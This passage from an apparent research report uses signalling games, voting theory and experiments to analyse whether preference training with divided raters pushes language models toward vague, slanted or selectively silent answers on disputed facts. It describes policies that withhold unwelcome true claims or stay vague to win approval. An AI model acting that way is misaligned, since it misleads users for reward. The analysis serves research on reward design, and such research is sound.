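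With a bonus between 0.8 and 1.2, however, the sender prefers vagueness only when the claim is false. When the claim is true, the sender does better by saying so, and camp members have reason to believe it, because a sender who knew the claim was false would not want to call it true. They can then infer from a vague answer that the claim is false. So vagueness should break down before the bonus is large enough to make the sender dislike it in both states (own arithmetic).

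If the camps demand strong support, a vague answer earns only $t/2$, and the truth earns more in both states whatever the bonus. When the bonus is at least 0.2, honesty is an equilibrium, and the sender and both camps prefer it to vagueness. Farrell and Gibbons test a vague equilibrium by asking whether the sender could break out of it by unexpectedly saying, "The claim is false, and you can see that I would have no reason to say so if it were true." In a coherent game, such a speech almost always works if honesty is an equilibrium. Here it fails for bonuses below 0.8, because a sender facing two dissatisfied camps would like either statement to be believed, true or not (own arithmetic). The parties would have to reach the honest equilibrium some other way, perhaps because they all expect it.

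Below a bonus of 0.2, a sender facing demanding camps can't be fully honest but can still convey some information. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, point out that Farrell and Gibbons consider only senders and receivers who don't randomise, and that some information can get through in the "no communication" case if they do. In the running example with no bonus, there is an equilibrium in which the sender says "the cameras reduced accidents" every time it is true and one time in three when it is false. Someone who hears this gives the claim a probability of 3/4, which leaves a member of camp A indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. If she accepts it two times in three, the sender earns $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$ by making the claim and also 0.4 by admitting it is false, so is willing to do either (own arithmetic). The sender's policy is therefore slanted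 towards the larger camp, but the sender still admits a false claim is false two times in three and never gives a vague answer.

The results in these examples depend heavily on the thresholds. If approval instead rose smoothly with belief, so that camp A's approval was 0.6 times the probability it gave the claim and camp B's was 0.4 times the probability it gave the opposite, a vague answer would earn 0.5. Honest answers would earn 0.6 or 0.4 depending on the state, which also averages 0.5 (own arithmetic), so vagueness would have no advantage over many claims. Vagueness becomes attractive when raters approve of any answer that doesn't contradict them, and unattractive when they approve only of answers that support them. Knowing that raters disagree with each other doesn't tell us which of these is true of them.

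### Talking to the average listener

With two states, a sender who doesn't randomise reveals either everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov extend Crawford and Sobel's model to two receivers. Its state $\theta$ is continuous, so the sender can give partial answers. The bias also enters differently, because the sender wants both receivers to choose actions equal to $\theta$, while receiver $i$ wants an action equal to $\theta + b_i$. In the camera example, $\theta$ could measure how much the cameras helped, with one camp inclined to overreact to the evidence and the other to underreact.

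In private, the sender talks to each receiver as if the other did not exist. Goltsman and Pavlov prove that in public, a sender who cares equally about both behaves as if it faced a single receiver with their average bias. With equal numbers of receivers whose biases are $-1/2$ and $+1/2$, the average is zero, so the sender can reveal the state exactly. Neither receiver would have learned anything in private, because a bias of 1/4 or more in either direction rules out informative talk. With biases of 0 and 1/2, the average is 1/4, so the sender can reveal nothing in public, although it could have told the unbiased receiver everything in private.

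The case of opposite biases is easy to check. If the sender overstates the state by $\Delta$ and the receivers believe it, their actions miss the truth by $\Delta - 1/2$ and $\Delta + 1/2$. The sender's loss is

$$\left(\Delta - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(\Delta + \tfrac12\right)^2 = 2\Delta^2 + \tfrac12,$$

which is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero. Overstating the state would bring one receiver closer to the truth but push the other further away by as much, and squared losses make the larger error count for more.

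For camps of unequal size, give the first receiver a weight $p$ and the second $1-p$. Let $e$ be the average value of $\theta$ among the states in which the sender sends a given message. Receiver $i$ then chooses $e + b_i$. Write $\bar b = p b_1 + (1-p) b_2$ for the weighted average bias. The sender's loss becomes

$$p(e + b_1 - \theta)^2 + (1-p)(e + b_2 - \theta)^2 = (e + \bar b - \theta)^2 + p(1-p)(b_1 - b_2)^2.$$

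The last term is the loss from the receivers' disagreement. It doesn't depend on the message, so the sender chooses as if facing one receiver with bias $\bar b$. Goltsman and Pavlov note that this weighted version holds for quadratic losses. For other losses, it holds only if the two weights are equal.

A 60 to 40 split between receivers at $-1/2$ and $+1/2$ gives an average bias of $0.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.1$. The sender would like the average receiver's action to be 0.1 higher, which is the textbook case worked out earlier. It allows at most two messages, one for states below 0.3 and one for states above (own arithmetic). The camps are as far apart as in the even split, where the sender could be fully honest, but here it can report at most whether the state is low or high.

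The number of possible messages falls quickly as the split becomes less even. I calculated the following values by applying the earlier bound $2N(N-1)|\bar b| < 1$ to the same two biases.

| Split between the camps | Average bias | Most messages possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | no limit |
| 51 to 49 | −0.01 | 7 |
| 55 to 45 | −0.05 | 3 |
| 60 to 40 | −0.1 | 2 |
| 75 to 25 | −0.25 | 1 |

A coarse message differs from the vague answer in the camera example. "The effect was on the large side" is imprecise, but it still rules out the states below 0.3. A sender with two messages tells each camp something that might disappoint it.

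Goltsman and Pavlov note that the public game can also be read as having one receiver, whose bias is equally likely to be either of two values unknown to the sender, rather than two receivers who both hear the message. This reading fits preference training better, because raters usually judge answers alone. For a 60 to 40 pool with quadratic losses, the calculation above still applies, with 0.6 and 0.4 as the chances of meeting each kind of rater.

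We can read the camera example the same way. If the bonus depends on whether the one rater who turns up gets the claim right, honesty still needs a bonus of 0.2. But vagueness becomes more attractive. When the camps are easily satisfied, the sender now prefers to be vague in both states up to a bonus of 1 instead of 0.8 (own arithmetic).

The more serious obstacle to using Goltsman and Pavlov's result is that their model assumes a sender who wants every receiver to act on the true state and shades its message only to correct for their biases. A policy rewarded by pooled approval has no such motive unless raters or developers supply it. If the reward depends only on whether each camp ends up with a belief it likes, the sender's payoff no longer depends on the true state, and balanced biases give the sender no reason to report it. The average-bias rule therefore describes a model trained with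 a substantial reward for accuracy, roughly the case of a large $t$ in the camera example.

With that qualification, both models imply that opposed interests among raters do not by themselves lead to vague answers, and can make honesty possible where a one-sided audience would have prevented it. In the camera example, vagueness wins only if the camps are also content with what they think when told nothing, and the reward for accuracy is too small to outweigh the approval that vagueness brings.

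### The theory in the laboratory

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the two-state model on 48 Princeton students, split across four sessions. In each round a computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result to the sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". Receivers saw the message and the payoffs but not the coin, and chose between two actions. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, covering six games. They then played 20 rounds in groups of three, with one sender and two receivers who saw the same message. Groups and roles changed at random every round, and the students earned money for their points.

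Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so Battaglini and Makarov could see the effect of adding a second receiver. The table gives the share of messages that were true. An uninformative sender should be truthful half the time. The payoffs in the table are the sender's gains when each receiver chooses correctly, first for heads and then for tails. I calculated these gains from the published payoffs.

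| Case | Gains from receiver 1; receiver 2 | True, alone with 1 | True, alone with 2 | True in public | Theory for public talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 10; 25, 25 | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25; −15, −15 | 96% | 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | −10, 20; 20, −10 | 43% | 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 10, 10; −15, −15 | 97% | 72% | 80% | 50% |
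| No communication | −15, −15; −20, −20 | 72% | 63% | 56% | 50% |

Under mutual discipline, senders who were close to uninformative with either receiver alone told the truth 94% of the time when both were listening. Under subversion, truthfulness fell as predicted, but only from 97% to 80%, rather than to the theory's 50%. The students seem to have been reluctant to lie, a pattern also found in earlier cheap-talk experiments. Each of the five games can be compared with two private games, and senders changed their behaviour in the predicted direction in all ten comparisons.

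Receivers did so in eight of the ten. In the game of one-sided discipline, senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's followed the message only 17% of the time. She should have trusted it, because the sender had more to lose with the other receiver. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that receivers in this position looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. Such mistakes became less common over the rounds, mostly in the games that were hardest to work out.

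Other experiments give less favourable results. Drugov, Hérnan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap talk with two audiences*, also find that public talk disciplines the sender, but much less than the theory predicts. They conclude that people reason fewer steps ahead when communication is public. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, study a sender who wants two potential competitors to underestimate a market, and so is tempted to mislead both in the same direction. Senders were more truthful than the theory predicts and receivers noticed, but the competitors' decisions to enter were no more efficient than without communication.

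The Princeton experiment supports the conditions for honesty better than any prediction about vagueness. Its senders had to say heads or tails, so they had no neutral message available. Its receivers had equal stakes in both states and started from a fair coin, which left them indifferent when they learned nothing. Unlike the easily satisfied camps, neither receiver would have reliably done what the sender wanted after an empty message. Testing that case would require receivers who initially lean in opposite directions and a sender who is free to say nothing definite.

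## What changes when raters judge the wording or the speaker

The conditions for honest public talk don't cover raters who score an answer by how close its wording is to their own view, or by whose side the speaker seems to be on. But political scientists have long studied candidates who take unclear positions, and economists have studied advisers with a reputation to protect. Applied to preference training, their models predict that raters who score wording will often get a clear compromise, and will get a vague answer only if each camp reads its own view into it. If raters judge the speaker, the policy should learn to leave out true statements that sound partisan.

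### Answers as positions on a scale

If raters score only the wording, we can treat an answer as a point on a scale and its score as depending on its distance from the rater's position. For the speed cameras, the scale runs from −1 (they achieved nothing) to +1 (they cut accidents sharply). Camp B is at −1 and camp A is at +1, and for now we weight them equally. The midpoint is a clear compromise, such as "the cameras cut accidents slightly", which can be false, unlike a vague answer.

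A distance of $d$ between the answer and the rater lowers approval by $d^2$ under quadratic loss and by $\sqrt{d}$ under square-root loss. The table gives the average approval across both camps (own arithmetic).

| Answer | Quadratic loss | Square-root loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear midpoint | −1 | −1 |
| Clear one-sided answer | −2 | −0.71 |
| Even lottery between the two sides | −2 | −0.71 |
| Vague answer that each camp reads as its own view | 0 | 0 |

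Quadratic loss penalizes large distances heavily, so the midpoint is the best clear answer. Under square-root loss, the first step away from a rater's view adds 1 to the loss and the second adds only 0.41, so pleasing one camp completely is better than half-pleasing both. If the loss is proportional to distance, the midpoint, the one-sided answer and the lottery all score −1.

The lottery could be a policy that gives each one-sided answer half the time, or a single unclear answer that raters think is equally likely to mean either one.

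None of these scores depends on whether the cameras worked. With quadratic loss and no reward for accuracy, a policy would score highest by offering the compromise, even when the evidence strongly favoured one side.

### Why a candidate might stay unclear

The idea of treating ambiguity as a lottery comes from *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972). In its model, an incumbent with a clear position faces a challenger who can only be ambiguous. According to the summary in *Ambiguity in Election Games* (Aragones and Postlewaite, 1999), the challenger can win only if a majority of voters like risk and have views close to the median voter's. A voter who likes risk prefers a gamble over positions to the average of those positions, as both camps do here under square-root loss. *Context Dependent Voting* (Callander and Wilson, 2008) objects that real voters are on average somewhat averse to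 risk.

Even if raters did like risk, averaged approval would remove the advantage that ambiguity has in an election. Suppose the incumbent stands at the midpoint between two equal camps and voters have square-root loss. Both camps prefer an even lottery over their two positions to the midpoint, so an ambiguous challenger wins every vote, while a challenger clearly on one side wins only half. But a lottery's average approval is the average of what its component positions would get, so at least one of those positions, stated clearly, must do at least as well as the lottery, whatever the loss function or camp sizes. With a 60 to 40 split and square-root loss, siding with camp A scores −0.57 and the even lottery scores −0.71 (own arithmetic).

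Aragones and Postlewaite assume that voters care intensely about their first choice and little about the difference between the others. This lets them avoid assuming that voters like risk. In their example, three equally large cities compete to become the capital. Suppose the cities lie along a road, and everyone values their own city at 1, the nearer of the other two at 0.2 and the farther one at 0. A candidate committed to the middle city would beat one committed to either end, but would lose to an opponent who rules out the middle city and leaves open which end to choose. Voters at each end expect 0.5 from that gamble and only 0.2 from the middle city.

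The opponent wins two thirds of the votes but has lower average approval, 0.37 against 0.47 for the committed candidate (own arithmetic). The argument also holds only with more than two factions. Aragones and Postlewaite point out that no lottery can beat an option that a majority ranks first, and with two factions of unequal size, the larger faction's view is always such an option.

In *The Politics of Ambiguity* (Alesina and Cukierman, 1987), the speaker is a party in office that wants to be re-elected but also has a favourite policy. Voters see only results, which reflect both the policy and chance. The party governs more moderately than it would like, so that voters expect moderation after the election too. If results revealed its aims exactly, this would not work, and the party would follow its own preferences. It may therefore choose procedures that make results harder to interpret,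 even when voters are mildly averse to risk. But if the party wants only office and voters dislike risk, it does best with no ambiguity.

A model trained on approval alone is closer to a party that wants only to win office. A developer with political views could have something to hide, but the mechanism still needs an audience that uses today's answer to predict what the developer will do later. *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections* (Alesina and Holden, 2008) also relies on an audience that makes such predictions. Its candidates need both the median voter and campaign contributors, so they announce a range of positions to appeal to both. A rater who scores the wording of one answer isn't predicting what the developer will do.

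### Do people read their own view into vague statements?

The last row of the table requires projection, meaning that each camp must believe the vague answer agrees with it. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested for this in an online survey of 1,001 American adults. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from much more to much less government spending on services. They then chose between a precise candidate, who took one point on the scale, and a vague one, whose statement covered three points. Half of the respondents saw candidates with party labels, and half saw candidates identified only by letters.

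In some cases the precise candidate stood exactly at the centre of the vague candidate's range, which is the closest match to a clear midpoint answer competing with a vague one. In these cases, 32% of respondents preferred the vague candidate without party labels and 50% did with them. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that the unlabelled version may have looked like a criticism of vagueness, since the candidates differed in nothing else. Across all cases where a respondent was equally far from the precise candidate and the centre of the vague range, 48% preferred the vague candidate without labels and 56% did with them.

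Tomz and Van Houweling also asked respondents to guess where a vague candidate really stood. They placed a candidate from their own party 0.32 steps closer to themselves than the centre of the range. They placed a candidate from the other party 0.11 steps further away than the centre, a difference that could be chance, and placed unlabelled candidates almost exactly at the centre. Respondents therefore projected their own views onto a vague candidate only when they thought the candidate was on their side.

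Suppose the two camps sit at opposite ends of a three-point range, each one step from the centre, and a rater at first thinks all three positions equally likely. Under quadratic loss, the vague answer scores −1.67 and the clear midpoint scores −1. Complete projection would be a shift of one full step. A shift of 0.32 steps, made by moving probability from the far end to the near end, raises the vague answer's score to −1.03, about level with the midpoint (own arithmetic). Projection of the size found among party members would therefore make a vague answer competitive, but only if both camps projected that strongly.

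Both camps will project onto a model only if each believes the model is on its side. If both consider it neutral, the survey suggests that neither will project much. If both think it leans towards camp A, camp A will project and camp B won't. Vagueness could still help the model then, because it raised candidates' support by 5.3 percentage points among members of their own party and made no net difference among members of the other.

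Later experiments also suggest that the benefit of being vague depends on the speaker. *Clear as black and white* finds that vague statements increased nonblack voters' support for white male candidates but not for black male candidates, and that voters were less likely to project their own views onto the black candidates. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas tested Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare during the 2020 presidential race. Being unclear gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the nomination and hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents.

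Some people may simply like open-ended statements. In Tomz and Van Houweling's study, even when the precise candidate held exactly their own position, 25% of respondents chose the vague candidate when there were no labels, and 40% did when there were. Neither a taste for risk nor projection can explain this. Careless answers may account for part of it, but their earlier research found an error rate of only about 15%. They suggest that some voters value flexibility. A rater might similarly give a vague answer credit for sounding open-minded.

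An answer can be vague about the facts and still reveal which side it favours. In *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences*, Sharma and Bhatt (2026) analysed 5,000 social media posts by American politicians that human coders had marked as partisan or neutral. Average agreement between coders was above 99%, although this is somewhat inflated because posts with a single coder count as full agreement. People seem to find it easy to tell whether a text is partisan, which a rater who judges the speaker needs to do.

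### How a true statement can damage an honest adviser

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) explains why someone with no bias might hold back the truth. For example, a public figure who favours a particular government health plan may keep quiet about it for fear that people will take her for a supporter of government intervention in general and stop listening to her on other questions.

Morris's model has two periods. In each, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an adviser receives a signal that is usually right. She reports 0 or 1 to a decision maker, who acts and then learns the state. The adviser may be good or biased, and the decision maker doesn't know which. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants him to believe the state is 1.

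The second period is the last, so neither kind of adviser has a reason to protect her reputation. The good adviser reports her signal, and the biased one always reports 1. The more the decision maker trusts the adviser, the more weight he gives to a report of 1, so both kinds want to enter this period with a good reputation.

In the first period of any equilibrium with informative reports, a biased adviser must report 1 more often than a good one. Otherwise, reporting 1 would not reduce trust in her, and she would always do it. A report of 1 therefore lowers the adviser's reputation even when the report is correct. Suppose signals are right three times in four, half of all advisers are good, and biased ones always report 1. If the adviser reports 1 and is right, the probability that she is good falls from 50% to 43%. If she reports 1 and is wrong, it falls to 20%. A report of 0 raises it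 to 100%, right or wrong (own arithmetic from Morris's formulas).

When a good adviser's signal is 1, reporting it truthfully leads to a better decision today, but reporting 0 protects her reputation. If she cares enough about the future, she will be tempted to report 0 whatever her signal. Her reports of 0 then carry less information about the state, so a false one does less harm today and becomes more tempting. Reports of 1 come increasingly from biased advisers, and as the decision maker discounts them, biased advisers gain less from making them. Morris proves that when the second period matters enough, first-period reports carry no information.

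The argument applies even if a language model's training doesn't reward being believed later. Morris notes that the analysis of the first period doesn't depend on why the adviser values her reputation, and a rater who gives higher scores to answers that seem neutral creates the same incentive. The good adviser also has a reason to be truthful, because a false report leads to a worse decision. Preference training provides an equivalent reason only if the reward depends partly on accuracy.

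### What happens when a rater marks down slant

Suppose a rater thinks the model is equally likely to be neutral or a campaigner for speed cameras. She expects a campaigner always to say that the cameras worked, and a neutral model to report what it knows and only rarely avoid the question. She scores each answer by how likely she thinks the model is to be neutral after reading it. "The cameras reduced accidents" scores about 1/3, and "the cameras did not reduce accidents" scores 1. Avoiding the question also scores 1, because she thinks only a neutral model would do it.

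Suppose a separate fact-check adds $k$ to the score of a correct claim and subtracts $k$ from that of a false one. If the cameras worked, saying so scores $1/3 + k$, denying it scores $1 - k$, and avoiding the question scores 1. Avoidance is best for any $k$ between 0 and 2/3. If the cameras failed, saying so scores $1 + k$, more than any other answer. The policy therefore reports that cameras failed when they did, and avoids the question when they worked (own arithmetic). Every claim it makes is true, but someone who takes many of its answers at face value will think that cameras work less often than they do.

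A reader who knew the policy could infer from silence that the cameras worked. Morris describes a harmless kind of political correctness in which speakers change their words but listeners still recover the meaning. Silence about the cameras would be harmless in this way only if readers could decode it. But raters who could decode it would also expect campaigners to use silence to convey the same message, so silence would no longer look neutral.

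When raters fall into two camps, they may suspect the speaker of bias in either direction. Morris considers two kinds of biased adviser with opposite aims and finds that truth-telling can survive when there are only two possible signals, but that reports cluster in the middle when there are more. In the camera example, avoiding the question is such a middle option.

Suppose each camp thinks the model is equally likely to be neutral or a campaigner for the other side. Camp A gives "the cameras reduced accidents" a score of 1 and the denial 1/3, while camp B does the reverse. If 60% of raters are in camp A and 40% in camp B, the first statement averages 0.73, the denial 0.6 and avoidance 1. If $k$ is below about 0.27, the policy again gives the vague answer, avoiding the question in both states. If $k$ is above 0.4, it gives the true answer in both. Between these values, it gives the true answer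 when the cameras worked and avoids the question when they failed (own arithmetic). In that middle range, only the larger camp is spared unwelcome truths, although neither camp rewards agreement as such.

Verifiable evidence may remedy this form of silence, because Morris's result requires information that the adviser can't prove. If she could show afterwards what signal she had received, concern for her reputation could keep her truthful. An answer that cites a source raters can check may therefore avoid the penalty that the same claim would receive without one. Morris adds that good advisers are also more likely to distinguish themselves from biased ones if they value telling the truth for its own sake.

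A concern for reputation may also restrain a biased adviser, and her reports help the decision maker learn what kind of adviser she is. *Good Lies* (2019) shows that a decision maker who cares enough about future choices can be better off with some lying, if most of the lies come from biased experts and so expose them. In preference training, this benefit would arise only if someone used the ratings to decide which model to trust or keep.

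### When raters judge competence

A rater may also use an answer to judge how well informed the speaker is. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) show that when readers judge news outlets this way, outlets may slant their reports even if readers want only the truth. In their model, some outlets always know the true state, while others have an imperfect signal that is better than chance. Readers can't tell which kind of outlet they are reading, but they think their own beliefs are probably right, so they expect a well-informed outlet to contradict them less often.

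Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the cameras worked. Half of all outlets are always right, the rest are right 80% of the time, and all report honestly. If an outlet reports that the cameras worked, the reader's estimate of the chance that it is always right rises from 50% to 53%. If it reports that they did not, the estimate falls to 44% (own arithmetic). A less reliable outlet whose signal contradicts the reader's belief may therefore prefer to report what the reader already believes.

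Such a reader seems to reward agreement, just like a rater who scores wording, but she has different reasons and responds differently to evidence. If she later learns that the cameras failed, her probability that an outlet is well informed rises to 56% if it said so and falls to zero if it told her what she expected, because a well-informed outlet would never have been wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less slant where the truth soon comes out, as in weather and sports forecasts, and more in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy. Rating an answer about speed cameras is more like judging coverage of wars or taxes, unless raters have time to check the answer.

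Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a survey as evidence that people judge sources in this way. Nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals believed all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. These differences fit their model, but they would also appear if people simply preferred sources on their own side.

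The same answer can gain a rater's approval if she judges competence and lose it if she judges slant. A rater in camp A who suspects the model of campaigning for cameras may find "the cameras reduced accidents" well informed because it matches her expectation, and partisan because a campaigner would say it. Attributing the sentence to the police department that runs the cameras should lower her approval if she is judging slant, but not necessarily if she is judging only competence.

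A mixed pool also weakens the incentive to confirm expectations. If camp A gives the claim "the cameras reduced accidents" a probability of 0.7 and camp B gives it 0.3, raters in a pool that is 60% camp A and 40% camp B will on average put the chance that the model is well informed at 49.5% after it makes the claim and 47.7% after it denies it. The gap is less than 2 percentage points, against 9 if everyone belonged to camp A (own arithmetic). Gentzkow and Shapiro find that in a market with both kinds of reader, each outlet can serve one kind and slant its reports to suit them. A single model could slant its answers this way only where prompts reveal the rater's camp.

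## How the reward combines the two camps

In the games so far, the sender's payoff was a weighted sum of the two camps' approval. But the data in standard preference training show only which of two answers a rater picked, not how much she liked either or which camp she belongs to. Different rules for combining these choices into one score can pick different winners, even when the raters and their opinions are the same. An and Du (2026) make the general point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training objective acts as an implicit voting rule.

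### What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, the usual Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count. In an election, this voting rule gives a candidate, on each ballot, one point for every rival ranked below them. In preference training, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer.

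The proof rests on one property of the best fit. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$, and let $\hat r(a)$ be the fitted score of $a$. At the best fit, no small change to a single score can improve the match with the data, which works out to

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) \quad \text{for every answer } a.$$

The left side adds up the shares that the formula predicts for $a$ against each rival, and the right side adds up the actual shares. If $a$ has a lower score than $b$, its predicted share against any third answer is lower than $b$'s, and its predicted share against $b$ is below one half. Its predicted total is therefore lower than $b$'s, and its actual total is lower too, because the equation makes each answer's predicted and actual totals equal. Answers with equal scores have equal totals. Ranking answers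 by fitted score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice, these conditions hold only roughly. But in a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted scores followed the Borda count closely.

Borda count uses only an answer's place in each rater's own ranking, so strong preferences count no more than mild ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A few users badly need the information. Pooled comparisons would train the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would benefit users more on average.

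Borda count and average utility rank answers in the same order when raters differ only by random noise that follows the same distribution for every answer. When raters form opposed camps, comparisons alone may not be enough to determine the average. Suppose half of the raters score an answer 3 points above its rival and the other half score it 1 point below. The answer leads by 1 point on average. If the gaps were 1 above and 3 below, it would trail by 1 point on average, but the comparisons would still split evenly.

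### Four answers under three rules

Suppose a prompt about the speed cameras has four possible answers, which raters score from 1 to 5. As before, 60% of the raters are in camp A and 40% in camp B. The clear answer, which the evidence supports, is that the cameras reduced accidents, but by less than camp A believes. The scores are assumed, and the last three columns are calculated for this report.

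| Answer | Camp A | Camp B | Borda count | Mean score | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided for A | 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Clear, evidence-based | 4 | 3 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Vague | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One-sided for B | 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 1 |

Borda count selects the one-sided answer for camp A because 60% of raters prefer it to each of its rivals. Ranking the answers by mean score selects the clear one, and ranking them by the lower of the two camps' scores selects the vague one.

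A Bradley-Terry fit to these comparisons gives the four answers scores of about 0.31, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.31. These scores predict that the one-sided answer for A beats the clear answer 55% of the time and beats the one-sided answer for B 65% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so the errors cancel in the total, as the equation requires (own arithmetic).

The clear answer has the highest mean score only when camp A supplies between a little under one half and two thirds of the ratings. Above that range, camp A's one-sided answer has the highest mean, and just below it, the vague answer does. Under Borda count, camp A's one-sided answer comes first whenever camp A has a majority. The two camps rank the answers in opposite orders, so when the camps are equal in size, every comparison splits evenly and Borda count ties all four answers at 0.5 (own arithmetic).

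Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool gains a badly written answer that both camps score at 2. Everyone prefers the clear answer to it, but camp B prefers it to the one-sided answer for A. The clear answer's Borda count rises to 0.65 while the one-sided answer's stays at 0.60, so the clear answer wins (own arithmetic). A developer whose comparisons include many poor answers may therefore reward broad acceptability more than the four-answer table suggests.

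Raters could also gain by misreporting their preferences, a weakness of Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues carry over from voting theory. In the original table, the answer camp B likes least wins. If more than half of camp B claimed to prefer the clear answer to the vague one, the clear answer would win instead, and camp B would score the winner at 3 rather than 1 (own arithmetic).

### The same rules as payoffs for a sender

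The mean score corresponds to the summed payoff behind both Farrell and Gibbons's conditions and the average-bias rule. To train on the mean, developers would have to collect numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to such ratings by least squares recovers the average exactly. But this average is meaningful only if raters who give the same score approve to the same degree. A camp could also gain influence by giving only extreme scores.

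Borda count also produces a sum, but of ranks. Let $R$ be an answer's place in camp A's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. When camp B's ranking is the exact reverse, its place there is $1-R$, and the sender earns

$$0.6R + 0.4(1-R) = 0.4 + 0.2R.$$

Without a separate reward for accuracy, the sender chooses the same answer as it would if camp A were its only audience (own arithmetic). Camp B's presence reduces the sender's gain from pleasing camp A to a fifth, which makes an accuracy reward more effective, as in the two-audience game.

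If the reward is the lower of the two scores instead of a sum, the sender can raise its payoff only by winning more approval from the less happy camp.

### Rewards that need approval from both camps

Developers who worry about majority rule might deliberately choose a reward of this last kind. A max-min reward gives each answer the score from its least satisfied group. A bridging score rewards approval from people who usually disagree, and a simple version multiplies the two camps' scores. In the four-answer table, the product is 12.25 for the vague answer, 12 for the clear one and 5 for each one-sided answer (own arithmetic). Both rules reject one-sided answers, as their designers intend, but they also rank the vague answer first.

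The incentive to be vague is easiest to see in the earlier case where approval rises smoothly with belief. Let each camp's score be the probability it gives to the view it favours, plus $b$ times the probability it gives to the truth. A clear, true verdict that everyone believes earns $b$ from the disappointed camp, while a vague answer earns $(1+b)/2$ from each camp. Under max-min, the clear verdict scores higher only if $b$ is above 1. If approval is instead pooled across camps split 60 to 40, the clear verdict scores higher whichever view is true, provided $b$ is above 0.2 (own arithmetic).

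Averaging lets approval in one camp make up for disapproval in the other. Max-min counts only the lower of the two camps' approval, so pleasing one camp can't make up for telling the other something it doesn't want to hear. The safest answer is then one that neither camp minds, and the sender can easily write one by leaving out the disputed fact.

Max-min rewards have one advantage for honesty: because either verdict disappoints one camp, a lie that pleases the larger camp earns no more than a lie that pleases the smaller one. Any positive $b$ makes the truth better than a believed lie, though the vague answer may still be better than both (this report's calculation).

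The result also depends on whether developers apply the minimum to each answer or to each camp's average over many questions. If half of the disputed claims are true, an honest policy gives each camp an average of $1/2 + b$, and a vague policy gives each camp $(1+b)/2$, so the honest policy is better for any positive $b$ (own arithmetic). A camp may accept bad news on one question if it gets good news on another, but a reward that applies the minimum to each answer doesn't account for this.

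A safeguard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers, could have a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of responses, some about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. When they instead estimated a spread of possible scores for each response and used a value near the bottom, the rate fell to 13%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. On a disputed claim, the bottom of the spread would roughly be the score from the less satisfied camp, so this method would probably favour a vague answer.

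### Can a consensus reward produce informative answers?

Text written to win broad approval can still say something specific if people who disagree on a question share some specific views about it. In an early test, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to look for such views (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*). British participants in groups of four or five wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. The model drafted 16 statements, a reward model used each participant's opinion to predict how far they would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest predicted average agreement.

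On questions where a group started out divided, at least one of the model's statements got at least mild agreement from every member in 41% of rounds. When participants rated these statements alongside opinions written by others in their group, they rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the statements were generic and inoffensive by leaving some participants' opinions out of the prompt. If the statements were generic, this should not have mattered. Those participants agreed less with the resulting statements, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the views of the particular group, though they could still have been vague.

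In a randomly chosen example about whether to lower speed limits, one of three participants wanted lower limits and the other two were broadly content with the current ones. The model generated a statement that the current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving too fast. This is clearly more than a vague answer, because it takes a side and adds a concrete proposal.

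Common ground is easier to find on policy than on a disputed fact. Someone who wants lower speed limits may accept stricter enforcement as part of what she wanted. But if the question is whether the cameras reduced accidents, an answer that offers camp B part of what it wants may be less accurate. Bakker and colleagues point out that they did not train their model for factual accuracy.

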